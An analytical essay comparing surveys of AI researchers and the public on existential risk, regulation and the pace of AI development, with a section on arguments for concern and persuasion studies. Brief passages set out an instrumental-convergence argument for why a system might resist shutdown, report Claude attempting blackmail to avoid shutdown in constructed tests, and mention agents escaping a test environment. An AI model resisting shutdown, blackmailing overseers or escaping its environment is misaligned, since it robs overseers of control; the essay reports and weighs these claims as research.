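The first results appeared in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). A fuller analysis of the worries came a year later from O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

The team found its participants through arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. It collected 43,325 papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language, posted between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random 99,516 of their 165,226 authors. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and participants were not paid.

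This population is broader than ESPAI's because researchers can post a paper without getting it into a leading conference. It includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Still, 75% of respondents said their job mostly involved AI. About 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and a quarter worked in the United States.

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. The analysis uses 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the people emailed, and 3,718 people answered the question about their main worry. The survey is larger than ESPAI, but a larger sample does not reduce non-response bias. The researchers assume some self-selection, which could bias the sample in a different direction from ESPAI's, since questions about responsibility and the public may attract researchers who already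 care about AI's social effects.

### What they named

The central question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and respondents answered in their own words. The team tried software that sorts texts by topic, found it unhelpful and read the answers instead. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 categories and assigned up to three to each answer. Karanam, the main coder of the answers, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories.

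| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General societal impacts | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI (superintelligent or sentient systems) | 2.0% |
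| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The 3% for existential risk in the team's abstract is rounded from 3.4%, or about 126 people. The figure depends on how the coders categorized answers. One answer under "disempowerment" was about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, which ESPAI would have counted together with extinction. Another, under "safety", said that general AI was approaching and "we are not ready". The five most relevant categories (existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety and disempowerment) add up to 12%. Some answers fell into more than one of them, so between 4% and 12% of people gave an answer in at least one.

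Twelve per cent is probably too high, because some answers about alignment concerned ordinary decisions made with unreliable software. But the misuse categories may include some fears of catastrophe. Karanam notes that few respondents said what kind of misuse they had in mind, and someone afraid of an engineered pandemic would probably have been counted under "malicious use". The 3% is best read as the share who recognisably wrote about extinction or an AI takeover.

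No single worry dominated the answers. Nearly a quarter concerned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use of AI. Researchers in universities and in industry were about equally likely to name existential risk. Those in industry were more likely to name hype (7%, against 4% elsewhere) and jobs (9% against 7%), and to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

### Benefits, general AI and training data

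Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of the researchers surveyed saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% saw more risks. In a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, 28% of the public saw more risks. Over a third of the public also thought AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers.

Researchers and the public agreed more about harms. Given a list from the British survey, researchers most often chose misinformation (77%), the use of personal data without consent (65%) and cybercrime (59%), which were also the public's top three. The researchers were in 92 countries, while the public survey covered only Britain and took place a year earlier, but the team found no substantial differences when it looked at researchers in Britain separately.

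People who think AI's benefits outweigh its risks may still think the risks are large. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Someone in that group could answer "more benefits than risks" and still want strict rules.

About half of respondents (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. The questionnaire did not define AGI or specify a date for it. Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% versus 10%). They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, though these were not necessarily the same people who worried about existential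 risk or alignment.

The survey's clearest evidence on regulation is about training data. Only a quarter of respondents thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. More than 65% wanted companies either to get explicit permission from creators or to let them opt out. The stricter option, explicit permission, was supported by 47% of university researchers and 43% of industry researchers, whose own employers it would restrict. In a British poll, 37% of the public chose it, but a quarter answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Among people with an opinion, support was close to half for both the public and the researchers.

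Two thirds also agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. The statement mentioned no law, so agreement does not necessarily show support for legal liability, and "the people who create" could mean an engineer or a company. Most respondents wanted advanced models to be open source, a term the questionnaire also did not define.

### The case against asking for probabilities

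O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately did not ask for probabilities. They argue that asking researchers for the chance of extinction treats them as having privileged access to the future, hides the uncertainty and disagreement normal in science, and leaves no room for respondents who would describe the risks differently. They also cite a finding from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. A precise figure from an expert may therefore suggest more confidence than the expert has.

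The objection about framing is a good one, because ESPAI's respondents could not tell AI Impacts that they considered extinction a distraction, whereas UCL's respondents could name hype as their main worry, and about 190 did. The claim that probabilities hide disagreement is weaker. ESPAI's individual answers varied widely, and AI Impacts published them. Headlines that quote only the median or only the 3% hide that disagreement.

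The team goes further and concludes that researchers see AI as "normal technology", a phrase it borrows from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. This conclusion fits respondents' worries better than their expectations, since half of them considered AGI inevitable. They could expect extraordinary technology and still worry mainly about how people will use it.

### The AAAI panel's survey

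The AAAI, one of the field's main professional societies, asked 24 experienced researchers to report on the state of AI research and surveyed its community for the same project. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were from academia and 19% from corporate research. Just over half were in North America, and about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025).

Respondents chose which of the report's 17 topics to answer questions about, so the results on each topic cover only the people who chose it. Only 31% answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI. Nearly all the percentages published for ethics and safety match whole numbers of people out of 160, so apparently about a third of the sample answered those questions, presumably the third most interested in them. Of this group, 75% counted misinformation among the most pressing ethical challenges, as UCL's respondents did. Fewer considered regulation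 a key strategy for AI safety (61%) than education (74%) or technical research (72%).

In the best-known result, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reports this as 76% of all 475 respondents, but the percentage was probably based on fewer people, as it was for other topics.

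Although respondents doubted current methods, 82% thought that the public should control any AGI that private companies develop, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. In the same survey, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

However, 70% of respondents opposed halting research until safety mechanisms exist. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* points out that some of them thought nobody could enforce a halt, so their opposition doesn't necessarily mean they thought the research was safe. The article describes the proposal as a halt until researchers can *fully* control such systems, which might never happen. A respondent could therefore oppose it and still support a six-month pause.

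AI has advanced quickly since then. In March 2025, the month of the AAAI report, researchers at the University of California, San Diego found that people in a Turing test mistook OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, and correctly identified the actual humans less often. According to Johnson, four academics at the same university have since argued in *Nature* that general AI already exists. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents could break out of a test environment.

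These advances don't settle whether the 76% were wrong, because newer systems owe their abilities to new training methods as well as to scale, and researchers still disagree about what would count as AGI. But the figure reflects what some researchers expected in 2024 or early 2025, and is a poor guide to what AI can do now. Henry Kautz, a member of the panel, told Gizmodo that even AI researchers underestimate the best systems, with perceptions "about a year or two behind the technology". If he is right, worries that depend on expecting AGI could have changed a good deal since either survey.

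### How far specialists are from the field

The Summit on Existential Security is an invitation-only meeting for people who lead work on catastrophic risks. Its organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

Conference authors who answered ESPAI's question about the next 100 years had given a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The lowest answer among the 59 specialists at the summit was also 5%, equal to the ESPAI median.

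The gap is probably real, but the surveys differ too much to measure it precisely. The summit's question did not specify AI as the cause, and at least one respondent had nuclear war in mind. More than two years separate the surveys. The summit's organisers also chose whom to invite, and critics complained that the invitations favoured people who shared a particular outlook.

The two groups were closer on the kind of danger they feared. Of the specialists, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example by creating a permanent authoritarian state. On average, the specialists slightly favored spending less on preventing AI itself from taking over. UCL's respondents also worried mostly about what people would do with AI, though few wrote about anything so drastic.

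### How "3%", "5%" and "over a third" can describe the same people

ESPAI's median of 5%, the 38% who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and UCL's 3% look like rival accounts of the field. They come from different samples, but one group of people could produce all three. Imagine 100 researchers who give these probabilities of an existential catastrophe:

| Researchers | Probability each gives |
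|---|---|
| 30 | 1% |
| 32 | 5% |
| 28 | 10% |
| 10 | 40% |

The median answer is 5%, and 38 of the 100 researchers give at least 10%. The mean is 8.7%, close to ESPAI's 9%. If three of the ten who said 40% then name extinction as their single biggest worry, and the other 97 researchers name misuse, misinformation, jobs or something else, UCL's coders would report 3% for extinction.

In this example, 35 people see at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe but name another worry. The open question allowed only one answer, and people may reserve it for a harm that is already happening or that they feel able to do something about. In UCL's survey, 77% of respondents ticked misinformation when they could tick as many harms as they liked, but only 8.8% named it as their main worry. That 8.8% doesn't mean the rest are unconcerned about misinformation, and the 3% likewise doesn't mean the rest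 are unconcerned about catastrophe.

The low share could also mean that respondents are not firmly committed to the probabilities they give, since someone who believed in a 10% chance of human extinction might worry about little else. The surveys cannot rule this out, because nobody has asked the same respondents both questions. Doing so would be easy, and it would show whether people who give high probabilities also name the risk unprompted.

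Writers also misread these numbers when they treat them as measures of optimism or pessimism. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) contrasts an optimistic majority with the ESPAI respondents who gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 10% chance. But a researcher who gives AI a 90% chance of turning out well and a 10% chance of an extinction-level outcome belongs to both groups.

Each figure is useful for a different question:

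| Question | Figure that answers it | Earlier figure to compare |
|---|---|---|
| What do researchers worry about most? | 3.4% named existential risk (UCL, 2024) | None |
| What probability does the middle respondent give? | 5% (ESPAI, 2023) | 5% in 2022 |
| How many think the risk is at least one in ten? | 38% (ESPAI, 2023) | 48% in 2022 |
| Do researchers expect scaling alone to produce AGI? | 76% thought it unlikely (AAAI, 2025) | None |
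| What do leading safety specialists believe? | Median of 25% (summit, 2026) | None |

Only ESPAI's figures could show a change since 2022, and the share of answers above a fixed threshold measures change better than the median. If ten of the 100 imaginary researchers moved from 5% to 10%, the share giving at least 10% would rise from 38% to 48%, but the median would not change. In ESPAI itself, that share fell by ten percentage points while the median stayed the same. UCL's question could serve as a baseline for the years after 2024, but only if someone repeats it and sorts the answers into the same categories.

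## Surveys on regulation and the pace of development

A researcher who worries about misinformation may want a new law, better engineering or neither. ESPAI's published results do not cover regulation, and UCL's clearest question about rules was about training data. The broadest evidence on what practitioners want from government comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and covers only people living in the United States.

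Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares a survey of 5,410 members of the public, conducted in August 2024, with a survey of 1,013 AI experts, conducted between August and October. The two groups are easier to compare than those in UCL's study because they answered many of the same questions over overlapping periods.

### Too little regulation or too much

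Pew built its list of AI experts from 21 conferences held in 2023 and 2024. These included NeurIPS and AAAI, trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit New York, and meetings on ethics and policy. Pew collected the names of everyone who had published or presented at the conferences, removed those living abroad, and found email addresses for 7,933 people. To qualify, respondents only had to live in the United States and do work or research related in some way to AI.

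Pew's experts probably include some lawyers, managers or social scientists, but most are likely to be technical researchers, because a large research conference has far more authors than a trade event has speakers. Two thirds of the respondents worked at universities and 21% at private companies, and 40% were students.

Pew asked respondents whether they worried more that the US government would go too far in regulating the use of AI or that it would not go far enough.

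| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Government will not go far enough | 56% | 58% |
| Government will go too far | 28% | 21% |
| Not sure | 16% | 21% |
| AI's impact on the US over 20 years will be positive | 56% | 17% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years | 20% | 35% |

*Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), the online chapter on these results, swaps the two "not sure" figures. The table uses the figures from the full list of answers.

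Experts were more than three times as likely as the public to expect AI to be good for the country, but almost as likely to fear weak regulation. Because 56% of experts held each view, at least 12% must have held both. Their other answers suggest how the two views fit together. Most were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI (70%) and about AI being used to impersonate people (65%), but only 25% were as concerned about job losses. A government can restrict impersonation without slowing AI development, so someone enthusiastic about AI can easily support such a rule.

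The experts and the public agree slightly less when only people who gave an opinion are counted. Two thirds of those experts feared too little regulation, compared with almost three quarters of the public.

The question also measures support for regulation only indirectly, because answers depend on the gap between the rules people want and the rules they expect. Someone who wants light rules but expects none would answer "not far enough", and so would someone who wants a ban. The question concerned the *use* of AI, so it is weak evidence of views on licences for training frontier models or limits on open weights.

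Only 12% of the people on Pew's list completed the survey. If 49% of the others would have said that the government will not go far enough in regulating AI, that would no longer be the majority view across the whole list. For "too far" to become the more common fear, non-respondents would have had to differ much more from respondents. Respondents favoured "not far enough" by 28 points, and non-respondents would have had to favour "too far" by about four.

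Pew's efforts to get more responses could have affected who took part. The first invitations drew very few completed surveys, so the team rewrote them to be more appealing and stress the topic's importance. It also added a $25 gift card after testing whether payment helped. The payment may have brought in people with little interest in the subject, but the new text could have attracted those with strong opinions about AI's place in society. AI Impacts had tried to avoid that problem by keeping its invitation vague.

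### Confidence in government and companies

Pew's experts feared that the US government would neglect AI regulation, and 53% had little or no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively. Only 13% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence. Similarly, 55% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The public was somewhat more distrustful, with 62% having little or no confidence in the government and 59% in companies.

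Pew also interviewed 30 of the experts. One, who worked at a university, considered regulation very important but thought hearings showed that members of Congress "don't understand it at all", and doubted that they could recruit enough people who did. Another, at a nonprofit organisation, wanted only limited rules so that the country could compete, but told McClain and colleagues that having no guardrails at all was "wild". Pew chose participants for a mix of backgrounds, so the interviews illustrate possible reasoning but cannot show how common it is.

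Distrust of government can lead people to support or oppose regulation, since those who think officials are incompetent may expect clumsy rules that go too far or expect companies to outmaneuver them. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, researchers also had little trust in national governments and trusted scientific associations most. The distrust is therefore not new, but the two surveys used different questions and scales, so comparing them cannot establish whether it grew.

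Experts' views of companies depended heavily on where they worked:

| Little or no confidence in ... | University experts | Company experts |
|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% |
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 56% | 48% |

The 21-point gap in views of companies is far too large to be sampling error. The eight-point gap in views of government is about as large as chance could produce with roughly 210 respondents from industry, and Pew describes the two groups' views of government as similar. People in industry may trust companies more because they see how much care their colleagues take, or because distrusting one's employer is uncomfortable. The survey cannot separate these explanations. Even so, about four in ten industry experts lacked confidence in companies. One of them told Pew that firms have "a ton of responsibility" but doubted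 that it has much influence on their decisions about what to build and how fast to release it.

Because of this gap, the overall figure for companies depends on the proportion of university and industry experts in the sample. If each group made up half of the field, the share lacking confidence in companies would be just under 50%, and if industry made up three quarters, it would be about 44%. The figure for government would barely change, at 52% and 50%. Most of the AI experts in Pew's sample therefore lack confidence in AI companies, but this might not be true of the people who build AI products.

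Working engineers' views are the hardest to determine, because Pew, like ESPAI and UCL, invited only people who had published or presented something. Pew included speakers from trade conferences, which brought in some people from industry who don't write papers, but these speakers may be unusually senior or have a product to promote. Pew cautions that it did not design the study to describe the AI workforce. Its industry figures are therefore a weak substitute for a poll of engineers' opinions on regulation.

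### A narrow test: AI with subjective experience

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked more specific questions about what governments should do, though about AI systems with "subjective experience", meaning systems that perceive or feel, for example by experiencing pleasure and pain. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and 825 American adults. Both groups received the same statements about how governments and developers should treat such systems.

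| Statement about such systems | Researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should regulate them now | 41% agree, 40% disagree | 66% agree |
| Governments should never regulate them | 78% disagree | 70% disagree |
| Governments should ban them | 66% disagree | 41% disagree, 31% agree |
| Developers should never choose to build them | 59% disagree, 17% agree | 31% disagree, 41% agree |
| Developers should begin safeguards now | 68% agree | 85% agree |

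Each respondent saw a random seven of the fourteen statements, so about 290 researchers responded to each statement. With a margin of error of around six percentage points, the researchers' split on immediate regulation is a statistical tie.

Researchers were no more willing than the public to rule out regulation altogether, but they were less likely to want it now. Their doubt that any AI already had subjective experience does not seem to explain the difference. The median researcher put the chance at 1%, but the public's median was only 5%, and two thirds of the public still wanted regulation. Most researchers also wanted developers to start on safeguards immediately, even though the problem was hypothetical.

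Support also seems to have depended on who was expected to act. Among researchers, support for immediate safeguards by developers was 27 points higher than support for immediate regulation. The public showed the same preference, with a gap of 19 points, which suggests that researchers were not simply defending their profession's right to regulate itself. The wording probably contributed in both groups. As Dreksler and colleagues point out, the statement on safeguards did not specify the risks or who faced them, which would make it easier to agree with.

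Results about conscious machines do not carry over to rules on deepfakes or cyberattacks, but they do show that researchers and the public may agree in one survey and disagree in another. The two groups were two points apart on Pew's question, which asked only in which direction the government was likely to err, and 25 points apart on immediate regulation of systems with subjective experience. They were close again on training data, a subject on which companies already had established practices. Tech Brew reports that 25% of industry researchers in UCL's survey would let companies train on any publicly available material, compared with 20% of the British public. The gap between researchers and the public depends on the rule, so one question cannot capture researchers' attitude to regulation.

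### Slowing or stopping frontier development

By autumn 2026 the political argument had moved from rules on how AI is used to how fast it should be developed. In November, Sandle reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, and presented this as a sign that unease had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

Searches did not turn up a report by the survey's organisers, so its sponsor, sample, exact wording and response rate remain unknown, and the result deserves little weight. More than half of a random sample of conference authors would be important news about the field, but the respondents could have been people on an AI safety mailing list, among whom such a majority would be expected.

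The result is hard to compare with ESPAI's question on pace, on which about 35% of researchers preferred slower progress in 2023. ESPAI asked about AI progress in general. "Frontier development" is narrower, and someone might want less of it but faster progress in medical AI. The comparison also depends on whether the new survey offered the current speed as an answer, as ESPAI did. A rise since 2023 in the share preferring slower progress would still be plausible, after OpenAI's disclosures and the employees' statement on pacing in July 2026.

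Combining "slowing" and "stopping" also makes the new result hard to compare with the AAAI survey. If 45% of researchers wanted to slow down and 7% to stop, it would be true both that 52% favoured slowing or stopping and that 93% did not want to stop. The AAAI survey's 70% against a halt could therefore be consistent with the new result even if no researcher had changed their mind. The American public also seems to distinguish between the two. A September 2026 poll found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

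Support for slowing down may also depend on whether others would do the same. At the 2026 World Economic Forum, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). A survey question about pace therefore mixes views on whether slower development would be better with views on whether rivals would cooperate, unless it sets cooperation aside, as ESPAI's did.

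The same paper, from July 2026, recommends surveying AI experts in the United States and China about the risks they see and the best remedy for each. It predicts contradictory answers and no clear majority. Such a survey would fill a gap, because Pew's experts all lived in the United States. Chinese experts' views matter because a pacing agreement that left out Chinese developers would not answer the usual objection about rivals.

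### The public in autumn 2026

Polls of the public give clearer results on pace. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (October 2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Roughly as many said the same about protecting workers, but only about half did about promoting innovation.

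About three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. People under 30 were more concerned than people over 60, so unfamiliarity with new technology probably doesn't explain the public's caution.

Eight months earlier, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found nearly the same level of concern, at 63%. The other answers differed more. In Pew's poll, 19% called the pace about right, 2% called it too slow and 16% were not sure, while the AP-NORC shares add up to 99%, so almost no one was counted as undecided. People without a firm view may have chosen "about right" or "too slow" in the AP-NORC poll and "not sure" in Pew's. Different answer options alone can therefore change the results of polls on pace by several points, which is another reason to be careful with the researchers' figures.

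The public's 64% and the researchers' 35% cannot be compared directly because the surveys were three years apart and asked different questions. People can think AI is currently developing too fast without supporting any measure to slow it down. The November report suggests that researchers' views are closer to the public's, but it is too weak to establish this.

### Whether support for regulation rose

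Placed in order, the available results look like a trend:

| When | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2022 | Language researchers | Should governments regulate NLP systems? | 41% agreed |
| May 2024 | Authors at leading AI venues | Should governments now regulate AI with subjective experience? | 41% agreed |
| August–October 2024 | Authors and presenters living in the US | Will the US government go too far or not far enough? | 56% said not far enough |
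| Published March 2025 | AAAI community | Is regulation a key strategy for AI safety? | 61% agreed |
| Reported November 2026 | AI researchers, sample unknown | Slow or stop frontier development? | More than half in favour |

No two rows share a question or a population. The first two results are identical, but this does not show that opinion stayed the same for two years, because one question was about software already in use and the other was about machines that most respondents thought did not exist. Press coverage makes such mistakes easier. The news site Improve the News reported the 2022 result as the share of researchers who think "AI should be regulated", although the survey had asked language researchers about language systems. Comparing that version with Pew's 56% would suggest a 15-point rise that no survey has measured.

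Support for regulation may well have risen after ChatGPT, but no survey has repeated a question about it often enough to tell. The results do show that practitioners as a group don't reject regulation. In 2024, the experts Pew surveyed feared weak rules twice as often as excessive ones, and 78% of the researchers in Dreksler's study disagreed that governments should never regulate systems with subjective experience.

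The 2022 statement would be the best one to repeat, since it is the only one in the table with a result from before ChatGPT. Asking a new sample of ACL authors whether they agree with it would at least show whether language researchers' views had changed. New answers to Pew's question would be harder to interpret because the United States changed its administration after the 2024 survey. Experts who now expect fewer rules could answer "not far enough" more often without wanting any more regulation than before.

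## Interviews, persuasion studies and accounts of changed minds

Surveys show how many researchers worry about AI, but not what would make them worry more or less. Studies that present arguments to practitioners and record their reactions give better evidence of this, as do public accounts by researchers who changed their minds. The studies are small and the accounts come from famous people, so neither can show how common such changes were, but they do show which arguments practitioners accept and where they stop agreeing.

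### The arguments for concern

The usual case for existential risk starts with the difficulty of specifying goals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Developers train an AI system to score well on some measure, which may omit something they care about. An AI with the goal of maximising a company's profit might cheat customers, because nobody knows how to write "don't exploit people" as a formula. The argument is weakest in its step from error to catastrophe, since most badly specified software just works badly until its owners fix it.

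Instrumental convergence offers a reason why they might not be able to. It is the claim that most goals give a system a reason to acquire resources and avoid being shut down, since a system that is switched off achieves nothing. No survival instinct is necessary. Suppose a system places value *V* on reaching its goal, and would reach it with probability *p* if it kept running and *q* if someone shut it down. If resisting shutdown has a cost *c*, the system gains by resisting when

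(*p* − *q*)*V* > *c*.

For almost any goal, *p* is larger than *q*, so the left side is positive. This shows that the system has *some* reason to resist, but not that the reason outweighs *c*, which includes any penalty for disobedience that the designers have built in. People who find the argument convincing reply that *c* would be small for a system much cleverer than its overseers. The formula also describes a system that pursues a goal over time, which a program that answers a question and then stops may not do.

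*AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in tests by Anthropic, its model Claude sometimes tried to blackmail the engineers overseeing it to avoid being shut down. Anthropic constructed the scenarios, so the tests show that a model can behave this way but not how often it would in ordinary use.

People can misuse AI even if it has no goals of its own. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers used a drug-design system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Language models could similarly give more people the expert knowledge needed to make a pathogen. But it is doubtful that even a terrible attack would lead to extinction, and an attacker would need materials, equipment and practical skill as well as knowledge.

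The argument from automated AI research is that if AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they can help build better systems, which can then do the work faster still. Suppose that each doubling of AI ability also doubles the speed of research. Progress then accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last one, and slows down if it takes more. Nobody knows which is true, and the calculation leaves out computing power, which researchers cannot increase just by thinking faster.

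### The main objections

Many engineers regard AI as a controllable tool that has no drives of its own and can be switched off. This fits their experience with programs such as those that detect tumours in scans. The view is weakest for agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf, which companies are building because customers will pay for them. It also assumes that someone will notice a problem in time to switch the system off, which is harder to take for granted since OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment.

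Others object that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument in two steps. The first is that discussing existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to the future. The second is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. They reply that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than warnings of extinction. More money could also pay for work on both kinds of problem.

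The paper's demand for causal evidence is reasonable, although one of its authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. But legislators have limited time, and they may have been distracted even if there is no evidence of it. The objection's main weakness is that it concerns attention, so the risk of extinction could be high even if every step of the objection were correct.

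Some sceptics also argue that there will be time to correct mistakes. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collect many versions of this objection, but they sort sceptical arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved" and so treat the question as settled. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who co-founded Google Brain, thinks the distant future is too uncertain to plan for and prioritises immediate, better-defined problems. He once compared fear of hostile AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the reply that humanity is already spending heavily on getting to Mars without having considered what people will breathe there.

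The safety researcher Rohin Shah made a better version of the objection in 2019. He expected AI systems to fail in small ways before they failed in fatal ones, so developers could learn from the small failures. His argument depends on the fatal failure resembling the earlier ones, and on developers fixing causes rather than symptoms despite commercial pressure.

If the worst AI failure might come without warning, it is hard to say what observation would count against the theory that AI poses an existential risk. The investor Marc Andreessen dismisses the risk as untestable for this sort of reason, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of concern, describes step by step how an AI might escape control. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzes both men's reasoning and concludes that they differ partly over what kind of claim counts as evidence. Yudkowsky's scenario is detailed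 but does not provide a test, so it does not fully answer Andreessen's objection.

### The Gates interviews of 2022

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates presented arguments about goal specification and instrumental convergence and asked what the researcher thought of them.

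The invitation offered payment and did not mention AI safety. This should have reduced the effect of people's opinions on whether they responded, but usually fewer than 5% of those invited from the conferences did. Gates thought the low response rate favoured friendly, sociable people with time to spare, who may also be more inclined to agree with an interviewer.

During their interviews, 55 researchers called the argument about goal specification valid at some point and 40 never did. For instrumental convergence, the figures were 55 and 36. This way of counting favors acceptance, because anyone who ever called an argument valid counted as accepting it. At some point 58 people rejected the first argument, so at least 18 took both positions within an hour, and many were clearly still forming an opinion as they talked.

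Their objections were mostly about engineering. People who rejected instrumental convergence usually said that nobody would design a system's objective that way, or that humans or other AI systems would oversee the system. Some expected the goal specification problem to be solved in the normal course of development, and others pointed out that humans also fail to do what their employers intend. Seventeen people said that misuse worried them more.

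Researchers who accepted the arguments had, on average, published more highly cited work than those who rejected them. The sample is too small to support a firm conclusion, but the result doesn't suggest that the arguments appeal mainly to weaker researchers.

Five to six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% had done something new at work as a result. This is a large effect for an hour's conversation, but Gates did not ask which way their beliefs had changed, and they were replying to their interviewer.

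Before ChatGPT was released, more than half of a sample of conference researchers accepted the central arguments, at least briefly, when someone explained them in person. This suggests that researchers could take the arguments seriously without public alarm. Nobody has repeated the interviews with a new sample, so they can't show whether the same explanation has become more persuasive.

### What researchers liked to read

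In a pilot study later in 2022, Gates and a colleague gave about 28 authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR eight introductions to AI safety. The participants rated how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* reports the combined ranking:

| Place | Author and piece |
|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, "More is Different for AI" |
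| 2–3 | Vael Gates, a talk on the interviews; Sam Bowman, on why language researchers should engage with safety |
| 4–5 | John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment"; Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" |
| Lower | Paul Christiano, on current alignment research; Ajeya Cotra, on why alignment could be hard |
| Last | Joe Carlsmith, a talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI |

Participants preferred technical pieces by machine learning researchers. In their comments, they objected to philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence. Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith were popular among effective altruists, so what convinced people already in the safety movement was a poor guide to what practitioners would like.

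The study measured how much participants liked each piece, not whether it persuaded them. A reader of the results pointed out that some of the better-liked pieces were less direct about existential risk, while Cotra and Carlsmith were the most direct. Steinhardt may have come first partly because he asked readers to accept less. Participants all read the pieces in the same order and knew who had written them, so the study cannot separate an argument's appeal from its author's standing in the field. The gap between the two best-liked pieces (5.7 and 5.4 on a seven-point scale) could easily be due to chance.

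### Field's survey of 111 experts

Severin Field, on a research fellowship in Cambridge, tried to measure persuasion directly in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Respondents rated nine statements drawn from objections in 42 of the Gates interviews, read a short text and rated the statements again. In the survey, AGI meant AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

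| Statement | Agreed before reading |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
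| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |

People most often repeat the first figure, which the abstract rounds to 78%, but it is weaker evidence of alarm than it looks. Because 43% thought the risks were overstated, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A researcher can think that colleagues should be concerned about a danger, as engineers should be about bridge collapses, and still find the public discussion exaggerated.

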